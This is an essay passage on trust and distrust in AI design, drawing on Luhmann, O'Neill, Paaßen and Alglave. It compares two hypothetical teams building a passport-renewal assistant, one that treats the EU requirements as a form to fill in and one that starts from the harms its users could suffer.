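Designers also need to know who would be vulnerable to whom, and in what matter. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) uses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A risk is possible damage from one's own decision, while a danger comes from outside. Once everyone can buy an umbrella, anyone who goes out without one risks getting wet. An official who uses AI to decide on applications takes a risk, but the applicants face a danger. Luhmann links trust only to risk, so on this view it makes no sense to expect the applicants to trust the AI.

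This is too strict as a definition of trust, since infants trust their parents without deciding to. It is still useful for designers to ask whether people can refuse a system, because a campaign encouraging trust does little for those who can't. If the passport office abolishes its paper form, applicants can no longer choose whether to rely on the software, and the office owes them more protection against mistakes.

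Some people have good reason not to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust notes that trust may be implausible where people feel only antagonism towards each other. An applicant whom the passport office once wrongly accused of fraud may be in roughly that position, and a friendlier screen would not help. Others may trust at first and later need to withdraw. If the software asks an applicant for her bank password, she should be able to stop halfway without losing her place in the queue.

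Other values can also outweigh trust. Some applicants find identity checks insulting and may trust the passport office less because of them. The office should keep the checks anyway, because without them a thief could more easily get a passport in someone else's name.

### Reliability, evidence, distrust or grounds

Some people would drop the word "trust" and talk only about reliability. Nickel calls the corresponding attitude strategic reliance, which means relying on something without supposing that it ought to take your reliance into account. This would keep engineers focused on failures they can count. But Nickel thinks "trust" is still useful for describing people's attitude to complex automation, because engineers stand behind the machine, designers give it a face and manners that invite trust, and people judge its answers as they would judge a speaker's.

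Nickel admits that the first reason applies equally to banisters and that the second is shallow by itself, but thinks all three reinforce one another. The second matters in practice even to people who reject the word "trust". If an assistant has a warm voice and tells users "Leave it with me", they may respond to it much as they would to a person, whatever its manual calls it. A team that wants people to rely on its product without trusting it should leave out the warm voice.

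The philosopher Onora O'Neill keeps the word "trust" but argues that more trust is a poor aim, since trusting untrustworthy people does harm. She would aim instead for more trustworthiness, together with evidence that helps people judge whom to trust and for what. Hasselbalch and Søe want a similar change for AI. Although Hasselbalch was a member of the EU expert group, the two write that people might trust a developer merely because it is good at public relations. They want to turn attention to companies' practices and business models, much as Angel does.

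This proposal depends on evidence that people can use. A 300-page security audit is evidence for an expert, but most passport applicants will never open it. A receipt number that the passport office can confirm by telephone is far better evidence for them, because anyone can understand it and an assistant that had lost the application could not easily fake it.

Paaßen and colleagues think that even good evidence about a system may not be enough to justify trust. They imagine a health insurer that uses AI software, certified by independent agencies, to estimate customers' future illnesses and set their premiums. A customer may still have good reason to distrust this use, because the insurer earns more if it overestimates the customer's risk, even if it never does so. Better software would not remove that incentive. They call this "healthy distrust", meaning a careful or negative attitude,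 partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular way of using AI. Zanotti wants developers to stop aiming for trust, while Paaßen and colleagues want people to recognise that distrust is sometimes desirable.

In some experiments, distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies were less helpful. But distrust also leads people to reject correct information, so designers can encourage it selectively. Peters and Visser describe advice from research on human-robot teams for when users trust a system too much, which is to show them examples of failures, the system's past performance and its limitations.

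Paaßen and colleagues also discuss the limits of their idea. People who distrust one thing have to trust something else. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis, for example, trusts their own experience, but a patient without medical knowledge may have nothing comparable to rely on. An employee who must follow the software's decisions can't act on distrust. Distrust could also delay useful systems. Paaßen and colleagues reply that past discrimination, surveillance and data theft justify some delay. That is convincing for a new use of AI, but less so for one that has worked well for years. They don't offer a design method, though making refusal easy would be an obvious start.

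Alglave proposes spelling out the reasons someone could have for relying on a system, since users decide whether to trust it and designers can only give them reasons to. This may be easier with agents than with a language model alone, because an agent has several parts and designers can put limits and checks between them. In a passport application, one part might look up the rules for photographs, another record how far the applicant has got, and another submit the form.

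Alglave distinguishes bounded agents, whose data, tools and stopping points designers fix in advance, from adaptive agents, which may take on new roles within explicit rules. Even bounded agents are hard to build, because language models can fail to follow their instructions. Telling the model not to look at private photographs is therefore a weak limit. If the surrounding software gives the model no access to the photographs, the model can't use them, whatever it generates.

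### Renewing a passport

Suppose two teams each design an assistant that renews passports for someone like Alglave's grandmother, who has to answer the door halfway through.

The first team treats the EU's seven requirements as a form to fill in, and everything it writes on the form is true. It adds a privacy policy and a consent box. For transparency, it tells users that they are dealing with AI and includes a page on how the assistant works. It provides a stop button for human oversight, a "try again later" message as a fallback plan, and logs for accountability. Because the company also wants users to trust the product, the team adds a cheerful voice and a badge reading "trustworthy AI".

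The second team begins by asking who could be harmed. The grandmother could miss a wedding abroad if her application fails, and someone could steal her identity if her data leaks. A stranger could apply in her name. Clerks would have to sort out any faulty applications. The team decides that her trust is useful only as a means of getting the right passport on time with little effort, and that she should refuse to continue if the assistant asks for anything unrelated.

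Alglave's pillars add detail. Relevance means the assistant sees only the identity facts and images it needs. Provenance means the grandmother can show she was the one who applied, and checkability means someone can compare her application with the official requirements. Accountability means the passport office is responsible for the process and can intervene. Legibility means she can understand what stage she has reached and what comes next. Contestability and redress give her workable ways to challenge a rejection and have a mistake corrected.

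The team then tests its design on 20 volunteers, after secretly putting a wrong birth date in each application. In this invented trial, only 4 volunteers notice the error in a long summary that ends with "Is everything correct?" In a second trial with 20 new volunteers, the assistant shows just four details beside a picture of the old passport, and 17 notice. The teams end up with different products:

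| Design decision | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can open | All the photos and files on her phone, with her consent | Her old passport and one new photograph |
| What she sees before it applies | A long summary and a page about AI | Four details beside a picture of her old passport |
| What happens when the doorbell rings | The assistant carries on and submits the form | The assistant saves her place and submits nothing until she confirms |
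| What it can pass to other programs | Anything the privacy policy allows | Only the application, and only to the passport office |
| How she knows it has worked | A cheerful message | A receipt number that the office can confirm by telephone |
| What happens if it fails | A message telling her to try again later | A clerk takes over and gives her a date for an answer |
| How the team measures success | Users' trust scores | Faulty applications, and how many planted errors users catch |

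A conscientious team could reach every decision in the last column by starting from the European requirements, and the questions in the expert group's assessment list would prompt some of them. But another team could answer the same list truthfully with the decisions in the middle column. The second team's approach costs more because it involves running the trials and paying the clerk.

The second team also has to make compromises. It must keep some record of the grandmother so that she can prove she applied, which slightly reduces her privacy. It decides to keep the receipt and delete its copy of her photograph once the office has the application. Asking her to confirm every step could catch a few more errors, but judging by the cookie project, she would probably soon stop reading the requests, so the team settles for a single confirmation page.

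### Lists with reasons attached

A sceptic might say that analysing trust is just a slow way of writing a checklist. The second team could turn its decisions into a list for the next project, and others who have analysed trust have also produced lists: Friedman and colleagues have a table of values, Nickel has two conditions, and Alglave has ten pillars.

The sceptic is right that analysis tends to end in a list, and there is nothing wrong with that. Regulators need one because inspectors can't repeat the analysis for every product and companies need to know in advance what the law requires. It matters whether the people using the list know what each item is for. A team that knows can leave out an item when the harm it prevents can't occur. For example, an assistant that chooses music for a party doesn't need an appeals process. The team can also recognise when it has met an item only in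 name, as when a company sets up an address for complaints and nobody reads them. If the team discovers a new harm, it can add an item, as the cookie researchers did when they added minimal distraction.

Alglave's list partly meets this standard. Every pillar has a purpose in the passport case. Alglave accepts that designers may sometimes trade one pillar off against another, and hopes that the pillars can be measured, but doesn't yet say how to measure them. Other cases might change the list. Alglave mentions facial recognition in shops, where the person most at risk is a customer wrongly flagged as a thief. The shopkeeper is the user, so making the system easy for the user to understand would do little for the customer. A designer would have to decide whom each pillar is meant to protect, a question that hardly arises when a grandmother renews her own passport.

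A reasoned list can also become a checklist later, when people copy the items without the reasons. A new team might take over the passport assistant after two years and inherit a rule that users must confirm their details on one page. If one manager then adds a question about marketing emails to the page and another adds a customer survey, the page still complies with the rule, but it is turning back into the long summary in which only 4 of 20 people noticed a wrong birth date. If the first designers had written that result next to the rule, the new team would have a good reason to refuse the survey.
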